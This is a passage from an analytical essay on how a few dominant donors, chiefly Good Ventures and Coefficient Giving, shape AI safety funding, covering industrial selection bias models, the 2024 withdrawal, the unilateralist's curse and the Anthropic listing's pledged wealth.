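Some donors publish their priorities. Tallinn's website lists the measures he most wants to support: certification of data centres, speed limits for AI, liability laws, labelling rules, committees that could veto the release of AI systems, and global off-switches. The list is unusually specific, and it mostly describes laws rather than research. Because it is public, critics can challenge particular items, for example by arguing that governments will never agree on a global off-switch.

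Tallinn presumably chose these measures because he thinks they would work, but applicants who want his money would have the same reason to propose an off-switch if it were only his personal preference. SFF's procedure weakens that incentive because separate groups of evaluators recommend how to spend separate sums and often disagree, though the donors make the final decisions.

A donor can also veto a single grant. Good Ventures can refuse anything that Coefficient Giving's staff recommend, and outsiders seldom hear about it. Counting the refusals would reveal little about the donors' influence, because staff learn what not to send. For example, a programme officer might have time to investigate only one of two grants. The first would do 100 units of good, and the donors approve such grants 95% of the time. The second would do 150, but the donors are uneasy about that kind of work and approve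 it half the time. The expected values are 95 and 75, so the officer sensibly investigates the first. After a year of such choices, the donors will have approved 95% of the grants that reached them and will appear to interfere very little.

Applicants can make the same calculation before the officer does. Lewars watched organisations do roughly this when they asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea.

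When a dominant funder leaves an area, grantees who had planned around its money all start looking for replacement funding at once. A commenter on Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal compared this to a mass layoff, which is harder on each worker than being laid off individually, and argued that a dominant funder owes its grantees a slower exit.

### Choosing among honest researchers

A funder can shift a field's conclusions without asking any researcher to change their mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use drugs for irregular heartbeats as their main example. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

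Drug companies paid for the quicker studies. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and chaired the companies' conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could honestly say the money had not changed his mind.

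Holman and Bruner added this to Zollman's model of doctors choosing between treatments. Twenty researchers choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Unlike Zollman's doctors, they differ in how many trials they run per round, initially 50 to 100. Each researcher's method also makes each option look somewhat better or worse than it is. In every round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining colleague, most likely a productive one.

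The company gives extra trials to every researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. These researchers then influence their colleagues' beliefs more and train more of the newcomers.

The more money the company gave, the less likely the group was to settle on the better option. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because the company then had no basis for selecting among them. This complicates the case for variety, since different methods protect a field from shared errors but also give a selective funder something to choose from.

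In a simpler version of the model, ten laboratories test a training technique that is meant to make AI models honest but does not. Five use a quick test that wrongly gives a favourable result 60% of the time, and five use a slow test that does so 30% of the time. Each laboratory runs ten studies a year. A funder who likes the quick test then triples the output of the laboratories that use it.

| | Quick studies | Slow studies | Favourable results |
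|---|---|---|---|
| No extra funding | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| First funder triples the quick laboratories' output | 150 | 50 | 52.5% |
| Second funder also adds 150 studies at the most productive laboratories | 300 | 50 | 55.7% |
| Second funder instead spreads the 150 studies evenly | 225 | 125 | 49.3% |

The first funder moves favourable results from a minority to a majority, although no laboratory has changed its method. If newcomers choose a laboratory to learn from in proportion to its output, 75% of them will learn the quick test, up from 50%.

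The second funder has no preference between the tests, but makes the bias worse by rewarding productivity that the first funder paid for. Holman and Bruner found the same in their simulations, where an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers did harm, while one that ignored company-funded work when judging productivity did a lot of good. A small AI safety donor who backs the groups with the best records could similarly be repeating Coefficient Giving's choices.

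The original model's obvious weakness is that the company knows every researcher's bias in advance. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, made the company learn from results instead. The company still pulled the researchers towards the wrong answer, and did so more easily when their methods were more varied. Adding a funder who gave money at random seemed to counteract the bias.

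Companies' selection of which researchers to fund could also help explain a puzzle in the medical evidence. Company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do, yet their methods score at least as well on standard quality checks. If companies mainly corrupted researchers, the methods would probably show more signs of it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) extends the argument to technology firms. It adds that a company can fund real, even important, research that draws attention away from its product's design and towards its users.

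Donors have no product to sell, so the model fits AI companies better than it fits Tuna, Moskovitz or Tallinn. But the arithmetic does not depend on the funder's motive. If the first funder had sincerely preferred the slow test and tripled the output of the laboratories using it, favourable results would have fallen to 37.5%, which is closer to the truth. A dominant funder amplifies whatever it selects for, which helps the field when the funder selects well. Cardiologists eventually had a trial that showed which method had misled them. AI safety researchers have no equivalent, so a funder's preference for one method could go untested for a long time.

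Publicity can strengthen the effect. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, argue that a company gains most by funding researchers with convenient methods and then spreading their results selectively. Tuna and Moskovitz's money supports both research and journalism about AI, though the Tarbell Center's fellows control their own reporting.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

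The clearest case of donor preference in AI safety became public on 14 June 2024, when Berger shared *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, add no new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the work had "stretched us too thin". It told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

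That was kind, but it also meant they could not win the money back by doing better work. Good Ventures accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

Neither organisation published a list of what it had dropped. Outsiders pieced one together from Berger's post, the comments below it and an update that Berger's organisation added in October 2025.

| Area | What happened in 2024 | What happened later |
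|---|---|---|
| Digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern | Good Ventures declined to fund it as a new area | It reopened to such grants in October 2025 |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Good Ventures limited what it would consider | It agreed to consider a wider range, case by case |
| Long-range strategy and futurism | Good Ventures limited what it would consider | It agreed to consider some grants, case by case |
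| Welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects | Good Ventures left, according to a commenter | Coefficient Giving was supporting shrimp welfare by 2026 |
| Parts of the rationality community, a network of people interested in careful reasoning | Moskovitz no longer wanted responsibility for it | Moskovitz became a donor to SFF in 2026 |

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics, and his replies gave all three kinds of reason. Some were judgements. He had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare rather than the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, and was not convinced. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough.

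Other reasons were the demands on energy, attention and political influence, which Moskovitz considered scarcer than money. Many people in San Francisco blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed him. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that someone else would be responsible for unusual grants, but the team replied that critics would still blame the couple.

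Moskovitz was also acting on personal preference. He did not want to discover again that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the measure that Karnofsky told funders to maximise in his essay on hits-based giving). His refusal therefore did not rest on what would do the most good.

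These comments also show how hard such a decision is to explain. Moskovitz at first agreed with a critic's summary that mentioned both reputational and other costs of "weird" grants. Many readers remembered only the reputational cost, so he withdrew part of his reply and complained that people kept ignoring the rest. Another commenter said that most of the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. If so, fear of bad publicity cannot fully explain the choice.

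Moskovitz declined to give more detail about particular decisions because critics in the effective altruism community used each new fact as another point of attack. He chose to be "less legible." Donors can reasonably want to spend less time arguing with strangers, but outsiders then know even less about which reason was behind a given decision.

### Who lost money and who stepped in

The best-documented critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He said Open Philanthropy had cut funding for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. He saw the policy as a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions rather than a shorter list of priorities. He thought people often studied digital minds because they believed it would help with AI risk, so a funder who cared about that risk should judge them on results.

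Habryka also argued that unusual research had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, and that dropping it would drive such people away. Moskovitz thought the movement's odder parts had put donors off. Neither had much evidence. Habryka had lost funding, which gave him a reason to think the decision unwise, but also first-hand knowledge of how it worked. In a 2025 podcast summarised in TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said Moskovitz's attitude to reputation changed in mid-2023 or early 2024.

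The sums were much larger relative to other funders' budgets than to Good Ventures'. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to its main AI safety work in 2024. Based on Good Ventures' statement, the dropped grants would be at most a tenth of that, or about $17 million, which is some 40% of SFF's total for all causes that year. SFF recommended more than $19 million in its main 2024 round after planning for $5 million to $15 million, so Tallinn probably covered part of the gap. It is unclear how many of the dropped grantees found enough money elsewhere.

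The withdrawal also affected people who never lost a grant. Berger warned that staff would need stronger reasons to recommend anything that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka predicted that staff would be unable to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" and disputed only whether the change was "huge". Based on Habryka's account of how people felt, Moskovitz accepted that the decisions had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it.

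The old arrangement had also discouraged alternatives. Habryka had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to let other donors distribute money as Tallinn did. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from both and declined to pay Lightspeed's running costs. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural funder, since money from Open Philanthropy would not have made the projects more independent. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. Two years later, he funded nearly half of SFF's main round.

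Good Ventures partly reversed the policy on 1 October 2025, about 16 months after announcing it. The next day, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appealed for other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It said it could typically offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. On that estimate, $10 million from a new donor would do as much good as $20 million to $50 million more from Good Ventures.

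The estimate gives a rough idea of how much good the donors' limits prevent, but those limits account for only part of the multiple. In the appeal, Open Philanthropy also argued that a wider group of donors would make a more effective coalition and that the field needed more money overall. Even if Tuna and Moskovitz dropped all their preferences, they could not provide the benefit of having other donors. Open Philanthropy also had a reason to make the opportunities sound good, since it was trying to recruit donors.

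The appeal suggests that the staff did not think all the excluded work was poor, since they were recommending to others work that their main donor would not or could not support.

### Shares, spouses and former colleagues

Money and personal ties can also shape a donor's preferences. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, values the stake at $500 million.

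Moskovitz's promise to return any profit to philanthropy removes most of the personal motive. But if the money goes to causes the couple choose, they still have more to give away when Anthropic's value rises. It isn't obvious which AI policies this would lead them to favour, because a strict law might lower the company's value by slowing it down, or raise it by keeping out smaller rivals, as Raji feared.

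The personal links are at least as close. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once led it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had gone to work at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who led the team that examined the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's priorities, left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Such moves are natural because few people have the right expertise, but they also give a grant officer who might want to work at Anthropic a reason not to annoy the company.

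Future donors could also influence what Coefficient Giving funds. Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic executives and reported that it was expected to be one of two main channels for donations from people made rich by Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings. One estimate put the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion. If Coefficient Giving funds a group that campaigns to shut Anthropic down, it risks offending people whose money it hopes to direct. More donors would reduce its dependence on Tuna and Moskovitz, but donors from AI companies would bring their own conflict of interest.

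Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mainly with staff. People who investigate grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that could overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff must disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the policy discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

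These rules are sensible and stricter than the precautions Karnofsky proposed in 2016. But the public summary includes no rule for the donors' own investments. It mentions former employers but not employers someone hopes to join, although a general clause about other interests might cover them. The legal team also works for an organisation whose board Tuna chairs, and published grants don't show whether anyone declared a conflict.

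### The malaria charity's shares

Coefficient Giving sometimes supports for-profit companies by investing in them, and so can end up owning shares. As of October 2026, it plans to give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity investments directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity that pays for mosquito nets. The plan is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

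Without the rule, Coefficient Giving might invest in a company that sells AI safety tests, fund a think tank that wants a law requiring such tests, and profit if the law passed. The rule removes this conflict of interest by directing the profit to mosquito nets.

The announcement covers shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments. It does not mention shares that Tuna and Moskovitz bought themselves, including their early stake in Anthropic, or anything that Tallinn owns. The words "by default" also allow exceptions, and the rule does not address marriages, careers or future donors.

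A subtler problem is that Coefficient Giving could offset the donated shares by cutting its own grants to this charity, which it has supported for 15 years and to which it made its largest-ever grant in August 2026. If it intended to give $100 million and the shares produced $60 million, it could cut its grant to $40 million. The charity would be no better off, and Coefficient Giving would have $60 million more for other causes, just as if it had kept the shares. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this, and the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion over six years, easily enough to absorb both the shares and the full grants. A public promise not to reduce its grants because of the shares would close the loophole.

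### Evidence that staff lead and donors follow

Tuna told Stanford PACS that she deferred to her colleagues on AI, which suggests that donors' preferences did not set the agenda. If they had, AI safety might have stayed small.

The 2024 episode supports her more than it first appears to. Berger apologised for Open Philanthropy's part in not foreseeing the decision. If staff had been carefully anticipating the donors' wishes, they would already have stopped recommending the grants and would have had no need to apologise. Moskovitz, one of the donors, said of the same history, "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much." He also offered to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He argued that his power came from the lack of other donors rather than from his board seat.

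Carlsmith's old team published long reports on how soon transformative AI might arrive, how fast it might improve and how dangerous it might be. One aim was to let a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff follow the reasoning and say where it went wrong. These reports are a different kind of evidence, because a donor who merely liked the subject would not need them.

The decision to take AI risk seriously seems to have come mostly from staff judgement, and most grants within the field probably did too. The donors' preferences mattered in marginal cases, where the work was strange or the people were awkward. But AI safety was itself a marginal case in 2015, and a field's next important idea may come from another one. The donors' deference to staff is also a habit rather than a rule. It lasted until Moskovitz lost patience, and since 2024 staff have had reason to guess when that might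 happen again.

### The malaria chief's complaint

Researchers in global health had a similar argument about another large donor, the Gates Foundation. In February 2008 *The New York Times* reported on a memo from Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, to its director-general, Margaret Chan. Kochi valued the foundation's money but feared that its growing dominance of malaria research would crowd out other views. He wrote that so many leading malaria scientists were tied to the same funding that they had become a "cartel", and that the WHO was finding it hard to get independent reviews of research proposals.

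Kochi's example was a plan to give babies preventive doses of a malaria drug at routine vaccinations. He thought the evidence was weak and complained that the foundation and scientists it supported were pressing the WHO to recommend the treatment anyway. Tadataka Yamada, the foundation's head of global health, disagreed with Kochi's conclusions and said the foundation encouraged outside review.

Kochi's example now looks weaker than his general complaint. Later in 2008, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the treatment the Gates Foundation favored deserved further investment, and in 2010 the WHO recommended it for parts of Africa. But the foundation had also paid for the committee's review, which is close to what Kochi was worried about.

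AI safety has the same shortage of independent reviewers, since one household supplies more than half of its money. AI safety also lacks two things that helped settle the malaria dispute. Doctors had tested the drug on thousands of babies, so a committee could check how many had fallen ill. The Gates Foundation also wanted the WHO's recommendation, which governments rely on when they choose treatments, so Kochi could delay the recommendation. The head of a government AI safety institute could write a memo like Kochi's about Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient Giving does not need that person's approval to fund anything.

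## Whether more donors would supply the missing check

Coefficient Giving does not need anyone's approval to make a grant, but it would have more reason to treat applicants well if they could easily get the money elsewhere. This market mechanism, which is on Grant and Keohane's list, barely operates in AI safety today. It could soon become stronger, because people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised very large gifts. How much those gifts help depends on whether the new donors make their own decisions and whether researchers rejected by Coefficient Giving can reach them.

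### Monopsony and exit

The textbook example of a monopsony, a market with one buyer, is a town where a coal mine is the only employer. If the miners cannot move away, the mine can pay them less than their work is worth. If a second mine opens and offers a little more, the first has to match it or lose its workers.

A dominant funder can make grantees wait for months, write long reports or accept a narrower project than the one they wanted. Suppose a grant is worth $1 million to a research group, and its only other possible offer is worth $200,000. The group will put up with as much as $800,000 worth of delay and compromise before it takes the other offer. If another funder would offer $900,000, that limit drops to $100,000. The other funder doesn't have to make the grant, as long as the group could plausibly get it.

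The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Exit can make voice safer, because grantees who could replace a funder risk less by criticising it. That would reduce the self-censorship that Cremer and others reported. But Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first. If the most critical researchers moved to a new funder, Coefficient Giving might hear fewer objections.

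Exit also hurts a funder less than it hurts a company. A shop that loses a customer loses revenue, but a funder that loses a grantee keeps its money and may be glad that someone else is funding the work. It suffers only if it wants to back the best groups or needs a good record to attract outside donors. Both apply to Coefficient Giving, so the threat of exit should have some effect on it. Even so, a rival funder would not make Tuna and Moskovitz explain their decisions to anyone. By Bovens's definition, a field with two large funders could have two accountability gaps. The second funder would mainly limit the damage from the first's bad decisions.

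### Lewars's case for a second Coefficient Giving

In July 2026 Lewars asked readers to choose between two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one with two Coefficient Givings of its present size. He preferred the second. His test for too much concentration is whether another funder could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He thought many of Coefficient Giving's grantees had no such alternative.

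Whether a grantee could replace a lost grant is a better test than the number of funders, though the answer depends on the size of the grant. A researcher who needs $50,000 has several places to apply, but Redwood Research's latest grant is worth more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. Replacing that annual amount would take more than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave in 2026, or about 18% of what Longview hoped to direct to grantees.

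Lewars gave several reasons for wanting a second large funder. A group's survival can now depend on one programme officer's decision. Clever people in separate organisations are more likely to catch one another's mistakes than the same people in one office. A scandal at a single dominant funder would hurt everyone it supports, as FTX's collapse did even though its foundation was a fairly small part of the field. He also doubted that any funder could be good at making grants of every size, since a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant to a new project need different timetables and checks.

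He also doubted that one organisation could spend the new money fast enough. As a rough rule, he was sceptical of any large grantmaker that claimed it could more than double its giving in a year, and he noted that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its current level of giving. Coefficient Giving is about to double its giving, from just over $1 billion in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. But roughly half of the 2026 total is for charities that GiveWell recommends, and Coefficient Giving calls that increase a one-off.

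Lewars uses Warren Buffett as a historical example. In 2006, Buffett promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a similar one, and many people praised him for putting results before ego. Lewars thinks a separate foundation would have protected the field better against scandal and brought in other views, while Gates could still have paid for his own grants. Buffett has since left the Gates Foundation out of his legacy plans, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts.

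Lewars conceded that adding funders would have drawbacks. New funders would poach experienced staff, who might bring the old funder's opinions with them. Their early grants would probably be worse. Two organisations would also lose some economies of scale, and both might fully fund the same project without knowing about the other's grant.

The shortage of staff is particularly serious in AI safety. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. Manifund counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams, so a second organisation of that size could not find enough experienced staff without taking them from the first. Lewars suggested recruiting from other fields, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who had recently lost their jobs. Some of them could run a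 grant programme well, but few could judge a proposal for controlling a deceptive AI model without long training.

Much of the advice for newcomers also comes from organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide for people considering the job, warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer, and that the guide includes interviews with Coefficient Giving staff. The disclosure is good practice, but someone who reads the guide and joins a rival funder may still bring Coefficient Giving's idea of a good grant with them.

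Lewars told readers to discount his argument because he advises major donors for a living. He thought donors should help a handful of other funders grow while also using Coefficient Giving, which he did not want to shrink.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also means that more people can approve a bad project. If each of several people can start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. This can be a problem even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with the case of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, partly to hunt them. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

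In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and each person goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If a project is harmful and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For ten funders who each have a 5% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

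By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to be funded when there are more funders. If each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all N funders reject it is 0.4^N, or about 1% for five funders.

| Number of funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few additional funders. With two funders instead of one, 24 more good projects in every hundred get funding, as do about five more harmful ones. Going from five funders to ten adds about one more good project and another 17 harmful ones.

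The best number of funders depends on how much damage harmful projects do. If good and harmful proposals are equally common and a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, three funders are best at these error rates. If a harmful project does more than about five times as much damage, it is better to have only one. The risk of funding a dull research paper by mistake is no reason to avoid having more funders, but the risk of funding work that helps someone build a more dangerous AI system might be.

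Lewars accepted that the curse is a serious objection, particularly in AI safety. He answered that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large new funders, and that a small number is safer than hundreds. That is true, but if fifteen funders each had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly backing a given harmful project, at least one would back it 54% of the time, so his argument is much stronger with three or four funders.

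All these figures assume that the funders make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on half of all projects every funder follows the same adviser, who is as fallible as they are, and that on the other half they judge separately. The chance that at least one of ten backs a harmful project falls from 40% to about 23%, but the chance that all five reject a good one rises from 1% to about 20%. If they always follow the adviser, the figures are 5% and 40%, the same as with a single funder. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also takes away the reason for wanting more funders. The earlier calculation about correlated judges concerned their average estimate, which improves as independent judges join, whereas the curse depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth.

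The figures also assume that one funder can pay for the whole project. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that the curse reverses when everyone has to agree, because then the most pessimistic person decides. If a good project needs money from all five funders, and each has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting it, it goes ahead only 8% of the time. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than the whole 2026 budget of most other AI safety funders, so a field of smaller funders might have struggled to start Resolution.

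### Ways to lift the curse

Funders can reduce the danger without merging. They can share their evidence before anyone acts, or each can require a higher estimate of a project's value because others might also fund it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should back any project with a positive estimate. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, about 1. They don't need to talk to each other, but each needs to know roughly how many others can act.

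Lewars was wrong to write that none of the remedies in the original paper was to give the decision to one person. In the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain that a group could lift the curse by giving authority to one of its members, even an arbitrary one, for example through a rule that only the tallest person may decide. They don't recommend that rule, because it gives no protection against the tallest person's biases, and they prefer that people defer to existing institutions such as laws. Lewars's claim that a funder with no peers has nobody to talk it out of a mistake is stronger.

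The curse may also matter less than the model suggests. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their preference for conformity. A strong rule of conformity might have prevented Open Philanthropy from deciding to fund AI safety in 2015, when few others would.

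SFF's 2026 round shows how hard it can be to tell the curse from the correction of another funder's mistake. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which administers the fund, did not facilitate some grants that the evaluators had recommended, according to Manifund. The company also said that it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. An applicant who lost a grant this way could try Lightcone Commons, where different people would decide. A grant from Lightcone would be an instance of the curse if the company had judged the project correctly, but would otherwise correct the company's mistake.

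### Pledges, projections and payments

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company charged $83 a share, raised a record $81.3 billion and reached a value of about $1.5 trillion. The listing put a market value on several large pledges, most of which have not yet produced any grants.

| Source | Estimated value | What still has to happen |
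|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders have to keep a pledge that they can revoke, and wait up to a year to sell |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's matching gifts | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders have to wait up to 180 days, and then somebody has to choose recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has to explain how the fund will work and when it will pay |
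| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation has to turn OpenAI equity into cash and choose recipients |

Anthropic's founders have each promised 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) made that estimate in October from the last private share price. Four weeks later the same pledge was worth $112 billion, although no founder had promised more. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

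Employees' gifts are closer to becoming grants. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which Anthropic adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. But shares may stay in donor-advised funds for years.

The most quoted projection comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and assumed that they would give away 10% a year, or $37 billion. The law requires private foundations to give only half that rate, and the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so even that minimum does not apply to it. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. If 1% did, the field would gain $370 million a year, much less than Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. At 5%, the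 new money would roughly equal Manifund's total for all AI safety funders that year.

Payments are far smaller. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It received its huge stake only late that year, so 2026 is a fairer test. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

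Only part of that is for AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, announces $50 million for 163 non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism. Anthropic has promised $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a scheme that places people in non-profits to help them use AI. These may be good causes, but funding them doesn't give a rejected safety researcher another place to apply for money.

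Some smaller funders have already put substantial sums into AI safety. Longview directed more than $60 million to it in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August 2026, which could mean raising money as well as granting it. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

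But many of these funders are hard to approach. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety grants. Longview has no open call and finds projects through its own research. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. Manifund counts twelve funders besides Coefficient Giving. Only six of them take general applications, and those six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, a sixth of the $852 million expected from all twelve. The smaller figure is the better measure of the alternatives open to an applicant whom Coefficient Giving has turned down.

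### Where the new donors take advice

New donors would reduce concentration only if they did not give through the largest funder. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders had added $1 billion to AI safety funding in 2026. If they had given it through their own organisations, Coefficient Giving's share would have fallen from 54% to 35%. If they had given it through Coefficient Giving, its share would have risen to 70%. Tuna and Moskovitz would have supplied a smaller share of the money in both cases, but in the second their organisation's staff would have chosen more of the grants.

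*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Berger said he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But the organisation already advises dozens of other funders, and in October it appointed a managing director to expand that work. A donor who follows its advice but makes the grants directly would appear in Manifund's table as a separate funder.

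Staff and information also move between the large funders. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on preventing disease with AI, and Berger says the two organisations compare notes. Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Comparing notes is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it can also spread one funder's blind spots to the others. That risk is smaller if funders share facts, such as evidence that a project is dangerous, but withhold their overall verdicts until each has decided.

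Astralis is probably the clearest case of a separate source of funding. None of its donors dominates, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. But it does not take applications, so only the people it finds can benefit from its independence.

### Exposure to AI share prices

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". More of the funding to examine Anthropic and OpenAI will come from people who own shares in them, so a crash would reduce that funding. The sums can change quickly. A *TechCrunch* estimate put the public benefit fund, employees' pledges and matching gifts at $156 billion on 19 November. Two trading days later, by Canelakes's calculation, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference was more than six times what all the funders in Manifund's count expected to give to AI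 safety in 2026.

A second funder does not protect a grantee from a fall in AI shares if both funders own them. If a research group gets half its income from each of two funders, and both cut their grants by 60% after such a fall, the group loses 60% of its income, just as it would have with one funder. A second funder would still help if the other lost interest. Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune is only partly independent of AI shares, since it came mainly from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is also investing heavily in AI.

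TNW adds that a fall in share prices would cut the budget just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. That would be true if the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, but if they fell because investors decided that AI was less capable than they had hoped, the field might also need less money. Donors can reduce the problem by selling shares early and setting aside several years of grants in cash, though Anthropic's founders and most of its employees cannot yet sell much.

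### Owners as patrons of their own critics

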